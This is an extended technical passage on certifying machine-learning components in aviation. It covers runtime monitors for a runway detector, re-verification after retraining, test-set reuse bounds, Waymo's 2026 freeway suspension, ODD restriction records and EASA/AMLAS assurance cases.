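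The researchers evaluate each arrangement with three measures, all expressed as shares of the full set of test images:

- **Safety gain** is the share of images on which the model is wrong and the monitor rejects the image.
- **Residual hazard** is the share on which the model is wrong but the monitor accepts the image.
- **Availability cost** is the share on which the model is right but the monitor rejects the image.

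### What the monitors caught

The researchers trained a small detector, YOLOv5-n, on the 64% of LARD training images that lay inside the landing cone, minus some set aside for validation. They tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. They counted the detector as wrong on an image if it missed the runway or drew a false box. To count as correct, a box had to overlap the true one by at least 70% of the area the two boxes covered together.

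The last two columns of this table follow from the published figures:

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Images accepted | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 100% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 79.5% | 19.6% |
| Out-of-distribution | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 80.9% | 19.9% |
| Out-of-model-scope | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 89.4% | 18.1% |
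| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 59.2% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors rejected 48% of the images on which the detector was wrong, but they also rejected 41% of all images. Rejecting that many at random would have caught about 41% of the errors. Among the images that all three monitors accepted, the detector was wrong 17.7% of the time, compared with 20.2% without monitors. Most of the measured safety gain therefore came from using the detector less often, although the researchers take the 48% figure as evidence that the three types of monitor complement each other.

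This comparison is partly unfair to the ODD monitor, which is meant to reject images outside the landing cone whether or not the detector handles them correctly. The availability cost counts rejecting a correct detection outside the cone as a loss, although the system does not have to work there. Even so, the other two monitors rejected about a quarter of the images inside the cone and caught only a third of the errors there.

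The out-of-distribution monitor rejected 19% of the test images. If its thresholds excluded the top and bottom 1% of training values for each of the four properties, it would reject at most about 8% of images that resembled the training set. The higher rate suggests that the training images, which show only 22 runways, do not represent how the 79 test runways look. If so, the rejections reveal a gap in coverage that the team could fill by adding images of more runways to the training set.

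In a second experiment, the researchers altered the test images with brightness changes, two kinds of blur, fog and noise, each at three levels of severity. They left out the ODD monitor because these changes do not affect the aircraft's recorded position. Some of the results were:

| Alteration | Images with errors | Out-of-distribution monitor: safety gain | Availability cost | Out-of-model-scope monitor: safety gain | Availability cost |
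|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 0.242 | 0.089 | 0.311 | 0.050 | 0.076 |
| Heavy fog | 0.293 | 0.281 | 0.666 | 0.080 | 0.090 |
| Medium frosted blur | 0.386 | 0.060 | 0.134 | 0.062 | 0.108 |
| Light noise | 0.319 | 0.319 | 0.679 | 0.039 | 0.114 |

In heavy fog, the out-of-distribution monitor caught almost every error by rejecting 95% of the images, although the detector was right on 71% of them. The researchers consider a high rejection rate acceptable for rare conditions. At airports where fog is common, such a rate would effectively exclude fog from the system's operating conditions.

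The monitor rejected 19% of the images with medium frosted blur, the same share as for unaltered images, even though the blur almost doubled the detector's error rate. This blur apparently leaves the four measured properties within their normal ranges.

The study concludes that the monitors leave too little availability for use in safety-critical systems.

### Whether a monitor can replace missing data

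A more ambitious design gives the learned component a lower assurance level and relies on a monitor for safety. Cima and colleagues discuss ASTM F3269-17, an American standard for uncrewed aircraft that takes this approach. Under the standard, a trusted monitor observes an untrusted function and switches control to a trusted recovery function when necessary. Cima and colleagues note that EASA does not recognise the standard as an acceptable means of compliance.

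Their example of where it can work is an aircraft that taxis by following the centreline in camera images. The monitor can stop the aircraft if satellite and inertial navigation show it too far off course, or if a conventional vision algorithm gives a different result from the network. Neither check depends on the network's training data. Stopping is also simple, although a stationary aircraft on a runway may be in more danger than a moving one.

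For harder tasks, recognising an unsafe situation may be as difficult as the task itself. A monitor that could reliably tell whether a box surrounds the right runway would already have to recognise runways. Cima and colleagues argue that developers would then do better to build that ability into the main function. They want the network, its filter and its out-of-distribution monitor to meet a high assurance level together, and adding another monitor cannot lower that level.

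The monitor must be tested too, which can take more data than testing the model. By the earlier formula, showing that it misses fewer than 1% of a detector's errors requires it to catch all of about 300 independent errors. A detector that is wrong on 20% of images produces that many errors in about 1,500 independent images, while one that is wrong on 1% needs about 30,000. A team that uses a monitor because it has no fog images also has none for testing the monitor in fog. The experiment used artificial fog, which, like any synthetic data, may not be realistic enough.

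An ODD monitor also cannot check a parameter that nobody specified, as in the wet-runway example. An out-of-distribution monitor might detect the glare in the image. But the box around a distant runway in the earlier illustration covered only about 690 of 4 million pixels, so glare there would hardly change the image's overall brightness. Cima and colleagues suggest measuring properties separately in different parts of the image, which would help only if the glare changed one of those properties.

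### When the fallback takes over too often

Every rejection sends the task to a fallback, which has its own failures. Suppose that a landing system makes 1,000 approaches and its detector would fail in 20 of them. The fallback, for example a manual landing by a busy pilot, fails in 2% of the cases it receives. The team can set the monitor to be moderate or strict:

| Setting | Detector failures accepted | Approaches sent to the fallback | Expected fallback failures | Total failures | Approaches the system completes correctly |
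|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 980 |
| Moderate | 5 | 215 | 4.3 | 9.3 | 780 |
| Strict | 1 | 619 | 12.4 | 13.4 | 380 |

The moderate monitor catches 15 of the 20 detector failures and wrongly rejects 200 good approaches. The strict monitor catches 19 but wrongly rejects 600. It lets through only 1 detector failure instead of 5, but total failures rise because the fallback has to handle many more approaches.

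A safer fallback changes the ranking of the settings. If it failed in only 0.1% of cases, total failures would fall to about 5.2 with the moderate monitor and 1.6 with the strict one. But using the fallback for all 1,000 approaches would result in one failure. The learned system would then be worth having only for another benefit, such as reducing the pilot's workload, though with the strict monitor the pilot would still have to land the aircraft in 62% of approaches.

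## Repeating verification after each change

The evidence for a learned component includes label checks, coverage counts, test scores and timing measurements. Each result applies to a particular version of the data, model or hardware. A result remains valid after a change if that version stays the same and the conditions it covers still match what the team claims.

Retraining invalidates more verification evidence than other changes do. When engineers alter one function in conventional code, they can trace the requirements it serves and repeat only the affected tests. A neural network uses the same parameters for every input, so adding haze images to the training data may change its response to a clear-day image. Engineers therefore cannot rely on the old model's test scores for the new model, even for conditions that the new data do not cover.

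After retraining, the check of the runway coordinates still supports the labels, and the coverage counts still hold for unchanged data. If the network keeps its structure, number format and hardware, it performs the same operations, so the team can usually keep its measurements of execution time and memory. The team must check the onboard version's accuracy again, because accuracy depends on the new parameter values.

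Retraining can lower a detector's overall error rate while introducing new errors. Suppose the old detector misses 100 of 10,000 test runways and the new one misses 80, but only 20 runways are missed by both. Retraining has then corrected 80 errors and introduced 60. If the two detectors were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 80 to 60 would occur by chance about 11% of the time. The safety assessors also need to examine the 60 new errors, which may occur in more dangerous conditions.

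### What each change affects

The entries in this table follow from how the items depend on one another, not from a standard.

| Item | New data, same ODD | Narrower ODD | Wider ODD | New architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety assessment | Update the failure rates; look for new types of failure | Assess the loss of the function and the transition at the boundary | Assess the added conditions and how often they occur | Repeat for the new parts, including failures they share |
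| DQRs | Keep them, but check the whole data set again | Revise the ranges and target distributions | Add ranges, distributions and combinations | Write new ones for each model's inputs |
| Data split | Keep related recordings in one set | Remove excluded data; check what remains | Reserve independent test data from the added conditions | Check the split for each model and between models |
| Training | Retrain if the new data are for training | Optional | Usually retrain | Train each new or changed model |
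| Testing | Test any new model over the whole ODD | Recalculate the results; collect more data if needed | Test the added conditions, and the old ones if the model changed | Test each changed stage, then the whole constituent |
| Monitors | Refit those that use training data or model internals | Move the limits and retest | Widen the limits, refit and retest | Reconsider what each monitor checks |
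| Operating limits | Keep them until evidence supports lifting one | Add the restriction and its fallback | Lift the restriction after verification | Check that each limit still fits the function |

Monitors are easy to overlook when a network is retrained. In the earlier runway experiment, the out-of-distribution monitor took its thresholds from the training images, and the out-of-model-scope monitor used the detector's internal values. Retraining on new data changes both the thresholds and the internal values. The stored table entries in a collision-avoidance hybrid are also specific to one network, because they cover the places where that network is wrong. A monitor that checks only the aircraft's position and attitude can stay as it is.

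Retraining can also affect a stage that nobody changed. If a new detector draws tighter boxes around runways, the corner-finding model receives different images, so the team must test the whole constituent again.

### Why a narrower ODD can invalidate test results

Narrowing the ODD requires new tests, even though the model stays the same and must handle fewer conditions. An average error rate depends on how often each condition occurs, and narrowing the ODD changes those proportions.

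Suppose a detector misses 0.5% of runways at airports with several runways and 4% at airports with one. If the first group handles 80% of landings, the average miss rate is 0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 4% = 1.2%, which meets a limit of 2%. If the team then restricts the system to airports with one runway, the same detector misses 4% and no longer meets the limit.

The team can discover this by removing the excluded images and recalculating the score. The smaller test set also provides weaker evidence. If 1,800 of 3,000 error-free landings remain inside the ODD, the team can claim only that the error rate is below about 0.17%, rather than below 0.1%.

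Recalculating the error rate from old test results is not enough if people use the system differently after the restriction. Suppose a daylight limit leads an airline to move some night arrivals to early morning, and landings with a low sun rise from 10% to 30% of all daylight landings. If the detector misses 1% of runways in a high sun and 8% in a low sun, its average error rate rises from 1.7% to 3.1%. Recalculating the rate from the old test set without its night images would still give 1.7%. If the team recorded the sun's height for every image and has enough low-sun samples, it can reweight the high-sun and low-sun results to match the new mix of landings; otherwise, it needs a new test.

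### Independence between data sets

*Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, a NASA report by Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024), defines data sets by their use. A test set therefore becomes validation data once developers use its results to change the model.

EASA requires independent data sets, though it might relax this for a component of low criticality. It also requires the data for both training and verification to be complete and representative, and it can be hard to meet both requirements. If a team has data from 27 runways and keeps each runway in a single set, a test set of five runways can hardly represent the world's airports.

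Any new data can break the separation between the training and test sets. New footage from an airport in the test set must not go into the training set, so the team should keep a list of the airports, flights and simulated scenes in each set and check every later delivery against it.

Sharing training data between models in a pipeline can also be harmful. Suppose the team trains the corner-finding model on boxes that the detector produced for its own training images. Those boxes are probably more accurate than the ones the detector produces in service, so the corner-finding model gets too few imperfect boxes to train on.

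### Reusing a test set

To see how much the reuse of a test set matters, let *e* be a model's true error rate and *ê* the rate it shows on *n* independent test samples. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits the chance that the two differ by *ε* or more:

P(|*ê* − *e*| ≥ *ε*) ≤ 2 · exp(−2*nε*²)

If the team accepts a risk *δ* of a larger difference, it can set the right-hand side equal to *δ* and solve for the margin:

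*ε* = √(ln(2 / *δ*) / (2*n*))

With 10,000 samples and 95% confidence, *δ* is 0.05 and the margin is √(3.69 / 20,000) = 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points.

Now suppose the team evaluates *k* models, all of which it fixed before seeing any result. The chance that at least one estimate is wrong by *ε* or more is at most *k* times as large, so the margin becomes

*ε* = √(ln(2*k* / *δ*) / (2*n*)).

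For 20 models, this is √(6.68 / 20,000) = 0.0183, or about 1.8 percentage points. Even 1,000 models would increase it only to 2.3.

These margins hold for any error rate, so they are wider than necessary for a detector with a low error rate. If the true rate is 1%, the rate measured in a single test of 10,000 samples will usually be within 0.2 percentage points of it.

The formula for *k* models fails when the team chooses a model after seeing earlier results. Suppose, as an extreme example, that coin tosses determine the labels of 10,000 test samples, so no model can be right more than half the time on new data. Someone tests 500 random guessers, inverts the answers of each one that scores below 50%, and takes a majority vote of all 500. The vote scores about 57% on the test set, although its true accuracy is 50%. This gap of 7 percentage points is about three times the 2.2 that the formula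 gives for 501 models fixed in advance. A team that keeps every adjustment that raises the test score is doing the same thing to a lesser degree.

The team can still calculate a guaranteed margin by counting every model it might have tested under any sequence of results. If it learns only whether each model passed, there is one possible first model, two possible second models, four possible third models, and so on. Over 20 evaluations, the total is 2²⁰ − 1, or about a million possible models. If the team sees the exact error rate, each result can take 10,001 values, and the total rises to about 10⁷⁶.

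| Use of a test set with 10,000 samples | Possible models | Guaranteed margin, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| One evaluation | 1 | 1.4 |
| Twenty models fixed in advance | 20 | 1.8 |
| Up to twenty, pass or fail reported, stopping at the first pass | 20 | 1.8 |
| Twenty, pass or fail reported, continuing after a pass | About 10⁶ | 3.0 |
| Twenty, exact error rate reported | About 10⁷⁶ | 9.5 |

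If the team stops at the first pass, the margin stays at 1.8 because the team tests another model only after a "fail", so the results do not influence which model it tests next. This works only if the team learns nothing else about the test set. The actual difference may be much smaller than the guaranteed margin.

In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) show that description length, a measure of how much information the results contain, can provide guarantees of this kind. They also propose a reusable holdout, in which the analyst can access the test data only through a program. The program compares each model's training and test scores. If the two are close, it returns the training score, which reveals very little about the test data. If they differ, the model has probably overfitted, and the program returns the test score with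 random noise added.

Each of these noisy scores reveals something about the test data, so only a limited number can be given out. According to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), the number of overfitted hypotheses the method can handle grows with the square of the test set's size, so doubling the test set allows about four times as many. *The Generic Holdout* proposes a different mechanism that works for a wider class of hypotheses, and suggests that researchers explore one data set freely and use the protected set only for confirmation.

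The reusable holdout is awkward for certification. Large networks often score almost perfectly on their training data, so the training and holdout scores may differ for every version, which would use up the limit quickly. The added noise must also be small compared with the requirement. Noise of half a percentage point would make the score useless for checking an error rate of 0.1%.

Developers can instead seal the test set by giving it to someone outside the development team, who checks its coverage and runs the tests. Allowing several attempts requires more data. Suppose a team must show an error rate below 1 in 1,000 and allows itself up to 20 attempts. To keep the total risk of a false pass at 5%, the team can accept a risk of only 0.25% per attempt. To pass, the system must then process ln 0.0025 / ln 0.999, or about 6,000, samples without an error, compared with about 3,000 if only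 one attempt is allowed. Using a fresh set for each of the 20 attempts at the same total risk would take up to 120,000 samples.

Reporting only "pass" or "fail" makes this saving possible, but the safety assessors also need to know where the model fails. Once the developers have examined the failures in the sealed set, they should move that set to the development data and obtain a new sealed set for the next baseline (frozen version). A separate diagnostic set lets them study errors without opening the sealed one.

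### What operation reveals

Even a sealed test set cannot contain conditions that nobody thought to include. Operation can reveal them, as when cargo aircraft exceed the takeoff function's speed limit. After an unexpected event, the team should reconstruct the conditions and compare them with the ODD and the data:

- If the event was outside the ODD, the team needs to find out why the system was active. The cause may be a monitor, an operating limit that users could not apply, or an ODD that is too narrow for real use.
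- If it was inside the ODD but the data contain nothing similar, the team has found a coverage gap and should also ask why its data check missed it.
- If the data contain similar cases, the team can look for the cause in the same way as after a failed data check.

Agogino and colleagues describe how developers can update a model that does not learn in service. The developers gather data over a set period or number of operations, train a new model offline, and replace the old one. The new model needs the same tests as any other retrained model.

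Field failures should not go straight into the main test set. Suppose a detector makes 10 errors on 1,000 randomly selected images, a rate of 1%. If the team adds 50 field images because the detector failed on them, the rate rises to 60 / 1,050, or 5.7%, which no longer reflects normal operation. The team can keep such images in a separate regression set that every later model must pass. If the team also trains on these images, it needs different recordings of the same conditions to show that the new model has not just memorised the originals.

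### Waymo's withdrawal from freeways

In 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, suspended driverless freeway trips, updated its software, resumed the trips and then had to suspend them again. Waymo described the first suspension in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which it submitted to the US road safety regulator on 2 July. Six times in April, its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo stated that the software had wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

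Waymo began installing an update on 16 June. The update recognises construction zones better, gives them more priority and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures and allow more help from remote staff. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June. However, Barmann (2026) reported on 30 July in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* that the return to Bay Area freeways was still a few days away.

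*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* dates one incident to 5 November, when three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280.

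On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The restriction applies to Waymo's permits for both deployment and driverless testing (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). The DMV cited repeated entries into construction zones despite earlier corrective actions (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). Waymo then suspended freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, its other freeway markets. It still carries passengers on city streets and tests on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

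On 19 November Waymo filed a recall of 4,488 vehicles for the closed-lane problem. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), the company attributed the problem to unusual circumstances in which a car may enter a closed lane and keep driving, and reported no collisions or injuries. This describes what the cars did but not the technical cause. Waymo's July explanation concerned only the spring events, and none of these accounts attributes the autumn incidents to missing training data. The June update may not have fixed the original problem, or the cars may have had a different one. The July filing lists the update's changes but gives no test results that could help show which.

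US regulators are asking a similar question about another Waymo update. Claims Journal reports that they want to determine whether software from late 2025 failed to prevent the cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Most of the violations came after Waymo had installed the software.

The freeway ban also narrows the ODD, which changes the remaining driving. Trips that once used freeways must now take other roads, so the cars probably drive more on fast main roads. Waymo's earlier safety results for city streets may therefore not apply to its city driving after the ban.

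As of 30 November, Waymo was still working on a remedy. The DMV's restriction will remain until the company corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Potter reports that the DMV has given no date for a decision and wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

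## Recording the changes and justifying them to certifiers

Waymo's July filing contains no test results, so outsiders can only guess at the cause of the autumn incidents. A certifier has the same difficulty with an aircraft system if the developer keeps only the latest requirements and test scores. After the team narrows the ODD, the data cover it and the detector passes its tests. The certifier cannot tell from those records that the ODD used to be wider, why the team narrowed it, or who now handles the landings it excludes.

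### What to keep

Seven records preserve that history. The set follows from the order of the work, not from a standard.

1. The gap report identifies the data quality requirement that failed, the version of the data, the size of the shortfall and its cause.
2. The list of options includes those the team rejected, with estimated costs and the reasons for rejecting them.
3. The decision names the person who made it, the people who had to agree, and any objections.
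4. The changed requirement gives the old and new wording and the layer to which it applies, with the system engineers' confirmation that they accept it.
5. The impact analysis covers every item that depends on the changed conditions. It separates work the team must repeat from results that remain valid, with a reason for each.
6. The new baseline identifies the exact versions of the requirements, architecture, data, model and tests that belong together.
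7. The residual risk statement covers what can still go wrong, who accepted it, and what evidence would justify lifting the restriction.

A change of onboard hardware or development environment also calls for an impact analysis because, as Bezzecchi and colleagues explain, earlier approval does not automatically carry over. They add that, under EASA's guidance, a baseline should be detailed enough for an auditor to trace each model version from the raw data through its training runs to the deployed model.

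### A completed record

In the example record below, the restriction to clear daylight and its cause come from Cappi and colleagues' landing system, but the identifiers, people, costs and results are invented.

| Record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Gap report GR-07 | Data set D-1.2 contains 10,000 generated images, all in clear daylight. The system ODD has no limit on weather or time of day. The data quality requirement is at least 500 images each for night, fog, cloud and precipitation, and the set has none. Cause: Google Earth Studio cannot produce these conditions realistically. |
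| Options considered | (a) Record real landings at 30 airports: 14 months, over budget. (b) Add a second simulator: nine months to show that its images are realistic. (c) Add an infrared camera: may help at night, but needs its own data and model. (d) Restrict the system ODD to clear daylight: loses 5,800 of the 10,000 landings in the operator's records for one year. |
| Decision and owner | The chief systems engineer chose (d) for now and started work on (b). The safety assessor agreed. The operator's pilot representative objected that crews would lose the system when their workload is highest. |
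| Changed requirement SYS-12 | Old: "The system shall locate the runway during any landing inside the approach cone." New: the same, "when the sun is at least 10° above the horizon and the latest airport weather report gives visibility of at least 10 km, no cloud and no precipitation". Layer: system ODD. The aircraft's operational domain stays the same. In other conditions, crews use the existing landing aids. The systems team accepted the change. |
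| Impact analysis | Repeat: safety assessment, data quality requirements, coverage counts and test scores. Add: a flight manual limitation, crew training, and a function that switches the system off when the sun is too low. Keep: the check of runway coordinates and the timing measurements, because neither depends on the weather. |
| New baseline B-5 | Requirements R-5, architecture A-2, data D-1.2, model M-1.2, test set T-1. The team fixed the new limits before it opened T-1. M-1.2 missed none of 260 independent real landings within them, which supports a miss rate below about 1.2%. The requirement is 2%. Also kept: the failed model M-1.1, trained on artificially darkened images, which missed the runway in 14 of 40 real night landings. |
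| Residual risk | Cloud may arrive after the weather report. A runway may still be wet, and reflect glare, on a clear day after rain. The safety assessor accepted both risks for pilot assistance only. To lift the restriction for a condition, the team needs realistic training images and at least 149 independent real landings in that condition without a miss. |

The figure of 149 comes from the earlier formula for 95% confidence: ln 0.05 / ln 0.98 is 148.3.

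The exact wording of the limit matters. Many pilots know the weather code CAVOK, which means visibility of at least 10 km, no significant weather, and no cloud below 5,000 feet or the local safety altitude, whichever is higher. A limit of "CAVOK only" would be easy to apply, but it would allow landings under a complete overcast at 15,000 feet, where the light is dull and the runway has no sharp shadows. None of the 10,000 images show those conditions. The longer wording is less convenient but matches the data.

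Recording why a restriction was imposed makes it easier to remove later. The reason can change, as it did for the good-weather limit in LARD 2.0. A team that keeps an old restriction for a new reason should open a new record, because lifting the restriction will require different evidence.

### EASA's objectives

In Issue 02 of its concept paper, EASA sets out numbered objectives and, for many of them, "anticipated means of compliance", which are its suggestions for meeting them. Eight objectives bear most directly on these records:

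| Objective | What EASA expects of the applicant | Record that helps to meet it |
|---|---|---|
| CO-04 | Document how people will use the system, including the operational domain, specific limitations and assumptions | Changed requirement |
| CO-05 | Document how end users' input entered the development | Options and decision |
| CO-06 | Break the system's functions down and allocate them to subsystems, constituents and items | Options, when another part takes over a condition |
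| DA-03 | Define the parameters of the constituent ODD and trace them to the operational domain where a counterpart exists | Changed requirement |
| DA-04 | Write data quality requirements for the training, validation and test data, including completeness, representativeness and origin | Gap report |
| DM-07 | Verify the data against those requirements | Gap report and impact analysis |
| DM-08 | Confirm that the ODD and the data sets are appropriate, and that the test data cover the whole ODD | Decision and new baseline |
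| LM-16 | Show that the data cover pairs of ODD parameter values | New baseline |

Among the suggestions under DM-07, DM-07-2 (representativeness) and DM-07-5 (independence between data sets) are especially relevant. DM-07-2 names the chi-squared, Z and Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests as possible methods. Stefani and colleagues treat it as a reason to document the source of each target distribution. They also record the artificial share they assign to empty bins so that others can reproduce the result. A gap report should include both the sources and the artificial shares, since either can change the verdict.

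Under DM-08, data coverage alone does not justify narrowing the ODD. In the example, the operator's landing records and the plan for the excluded landings support the case for narrowing it.

The numbers of EASA's objectives may change. EASA's rulemaking task is meant to turn the concept paper into generic rules and acceptable means of compliance, according to de Cacqueray and colleagues. Slides that EASA presented in November 2025 show that the proposal keeps some ethics objectives unchanged and moves others to the material on human factors and explainability. The slides do not cover the data objectives, so a team cannot assume from them that DA-04 or DM-08 will keep its number or wording. If the team's records cite the issue of the concept paper and include each objective's text beside its number, the team can later map the old objectives to the new rules without reopening the original decisions.

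The need to document data gaps is more likely to last than the numbering in EASA's proposal, which responds to Chapter III, Section 2 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. Article 10 in that section requires developers of high-risk systems to identify data gaps that prevent compliance and work out how to address them. The Act does not impose this requirement directly on aircraft, but Article 108 requires the EU's aviation rule-makers to take the section into account.

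### Tracing operating conditions to data

Public descriptions of the draft industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, explain in more detail how requirements lead to data. The draft has four main objectives at the system level: developers define the ML constituent within the normal system process, assess it with existing safety methods, describe the operating environment in enough detail to derive the constituent ODD, and set performance requirements for the system.

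De Cacqueray and colleagues number the requirements for their hypothetical refuelling system so that readers can trace one to another. The system requirement on clear and cloudy skies, S-OP-03, leads to the four lighting conditions in constituent requirement MLC-OP-01. These lead to data requirements DQ-06 to DQ-08, which cover the share of images in each condition and their lighting labels. If the team cannot obtain images of cloudy mornings, it cannot meet DQ-06, and it can trace the problem back to S-OP-03, which may have to change.

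Their second example, a drone that recognises military targets, illustrates how a condition can disappear on the way down:

| Level | Required surroundings |
|---|---|
| System | Desert, mountains, urban areas, coast, forest |
| Constituent | Snow, forest, sea, mountains or rocks, urban areas |
| Data | 20% each of snow, forest, sea, mountains or rocks, and urban areas |

The second row lists snow instead of desert, perhaps because another system requirement covers all four seasons. A data set with no desert images could therefore meet the data requirement. In the draft process, reviewers check that constituent requirements comply with system requirements and that data requirements comply with constituent requirements, which should catch the omission. The tables are illustrative, so the omission may be a simplification, but counting images would not have revealed it because it occurred when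 the requirements were written.

De Cacqueray and colleagues describe how to refine system requirements into data requirements, but they do not describe a separate step for passing a restriction back to the system engineers. Until the final standard provides one, a team can treat the restriction as a derived requirement, which EASA already wants passed to the system engineers and safety assessors.

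Some weaknesses may remain in the approved product. The slides by SAE International and EUROCAE treat a deployed model as ordinary software, which is "either correct and qualified (with or without Open Problem Reports)" or not qualified. An open problem report describes a known fault that remains at approval. Unlike a restriction, it leaves the affected condition inside the ODD. If a detector sometimes fails on wet concrete, the developer can exclude wet runways from the ODD, or keep them and declare the weakness. If wet runways are kept, the safety assessment must show that the failures are acceptable.

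### Building an assurance case

Records show what the team did, but a certifier also needs to know why those records justify approval. An assurance case sets out this reasoning as a structured argument. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026), which concerns a digital twin of UK airspace, describes the main elements. A goal claim states what the developers want to show, such as that a system is safe enough for its use. The context defines the system, its users and its environment. A strategy divides the argument into strands, and justifications explain the team's reasoning. Evidence supports the lowest-level claims.

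Agogino and colleagues define evidence as a product of the development work together with a statement that someone can verify. A file of test results alone does not meet this definition. Similarly, a spreadsheet of image counts becomes evidence only when the team adds a statement such as "every distance bin contains at least 50 images from at least ten airports", which a certifier can check against the spreadsheet.

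For the constructed daylight restriction, the goal claim could be that the system safely assists pilots during landings in clear daylight. Four narrower claims would support it:

| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Crews can tell when the system is available | Trials in which pilots decide from real weather reports | Pilots often decide wrongly, or use the system anyway |
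| The data cover landings within the limit | Coverage counts and a comparison with the operator's records | Clear-day landings include a condition that no image shows |
| The detector finds the runway often enough | The test on 260 real landings | The landings are not independent, or developers adjusted the model to the test |
| Crews can land safely without the system | Safety assessment and trials in which guidance stops during the approach | Crews have come to depend on the guidance |

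The last column is useful because a restriction can satisfy one claim while weakening another. For example, a tighter weather limit may improve the detector's score, but also makes crews land without the system more often.

#### AMLAS and iteration

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York published a widely used method for such arguments in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021). According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the committee behind ED-324/ARP6983 drew on it. AMLAS has six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data management, model learning, verification and deployment. At each stage, developers fill in a standard argument pattern with their own claims and evidence, so they build the assurance case as they develop the component.

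At the data stage, developers must specify and justify requirements for the data's relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. They keep a log of how they collected and processed the data, and later a log of their decisions about the model. These logs can hold much of the gap report and the list of options.

Under AMLAS, developers are expected to return to earlier stages when they learn something new, and how far back they go depends on the change. Adding haze images means repeating the data stage and everything after it. If developers restrict the system to clear daylight, they have to return to the first stage, because it uses the description of the operating environment as an input. AMLAS covers only the machine-learning component, so the system's own safety case must show who handles night landings. AMLAS also doesn't set the number of rounds, so developers need their own rule for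 when to stop.

*Ergo, SMIRK is safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2023) presents a complete safety case for SMIRK, an experimental emergency braking system that uses radar and a learned camera model to detect pedestrians. SMIRK runs in a simulator, and the researchers chose what they call a "minimalistic" ODD so that they could finish the whole case. They released both the system and the case for others to inspect.

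The example shows that a small team can work through every AMLAS stage and connect the resulting arguments. It is weaker evidence about coverage gaps, because a team with a narrow ODD and a simulator that can produce more images on demand does not face the hardest choices. The researchers also found that simulated data are particularly limited as a source of negative examples (objects that are not pedestrians). A real road contains far more of these than a simulator's library, so SMIRK's safety case does not apply to a real car.

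### What a sceptical certifier should ask

The team drew the daylight limit to fit its data, since the image generator determined it. That need not rule out approval, but the certifier should check that the limit has a physical meaning, that independent records were used to estimate how many landings it excludes, and that there is a tested alternative for those landings. A limit that excludes lateral angles between 2.1° and 2.6° because the detector failed there would deserve much more suspicion. An aircraft passes through that band in seconds, and no landing procedure has a reason to avoid it.

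The record of failed attempts is harder to check, because nothing in the final report reveals that a result is missing. The certifier can compare the model versions in the training log, the times someone opened the test set, and the reported results. If the training log contains versions 1.0 to 1.6 and the report covers only 1.2 and 1.6, the developer should be able to explain what happened to the others. An access log kept by someone outside the development team is more convincing than the developers' memory, and it also shows whether reuse has weakened the test.

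Whether operators can tell if a landing is inside the limit matters as much as the detector's accuracy. In the constructed example, 5,800 of 10,000 landings fall outside the limit. Suppose crews mistakenly use the system in 2% of these, or 116 landings. If the detector misses 35% of runways there, as the failed model did at night, it will miss about 41. In the 4,200 landings inside the limit, a 1% miss rate produces 42 misses. The crews' mistakes would nearly double the number of missed runways, and no test inside the ODD would reveal this. A satisfactory justification would include trials with ordinary crews and real weather reports, including outdated ones.

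EASA suggests several questions that aviation authorities can put to applicants, including what the system should not be used for, what evidence an authority can review directly, and what may need independent assessment. For a coverage claim, the authority could recalculate the image counts itself if it receives the metadata and the bin definitions. Judging whether generated images are realistic is harder, and the authority may want a specialist who did not help build the generator to do it.

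Bezzecchi and colleagues list six properties for which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) expects requirements and evidence: precision, behaviour, expected error, confidence, sensitivity to small input changes, and data completeness. Behaviour includes the model's output for inputs outside its ODD. An applicant that excludes night landings should therefore keep its night test results, because they show whether the detector reports nothing in the dark or puts a high-confidence box in the wrong place.

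### Where industry finds the guidance too heavy or too vague

Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, worry most about having to satisfy EASA and the FAA in different ways. EASA has written general guidance first, while the FAA is learning from individual projects. Without a common process, they argue, companies would duplicate certification work, and the cost would probably rule out machine learning. Their employers would bear that cost, so they have an interest in lighter requirements, but they do not ask for less evidence. They recommend that the authorities recognise each other's findings and publish more of their project-specific agreements for common uses. In the meantime, they advise companies to build components that can meet whichever authority's requirement is stricter.

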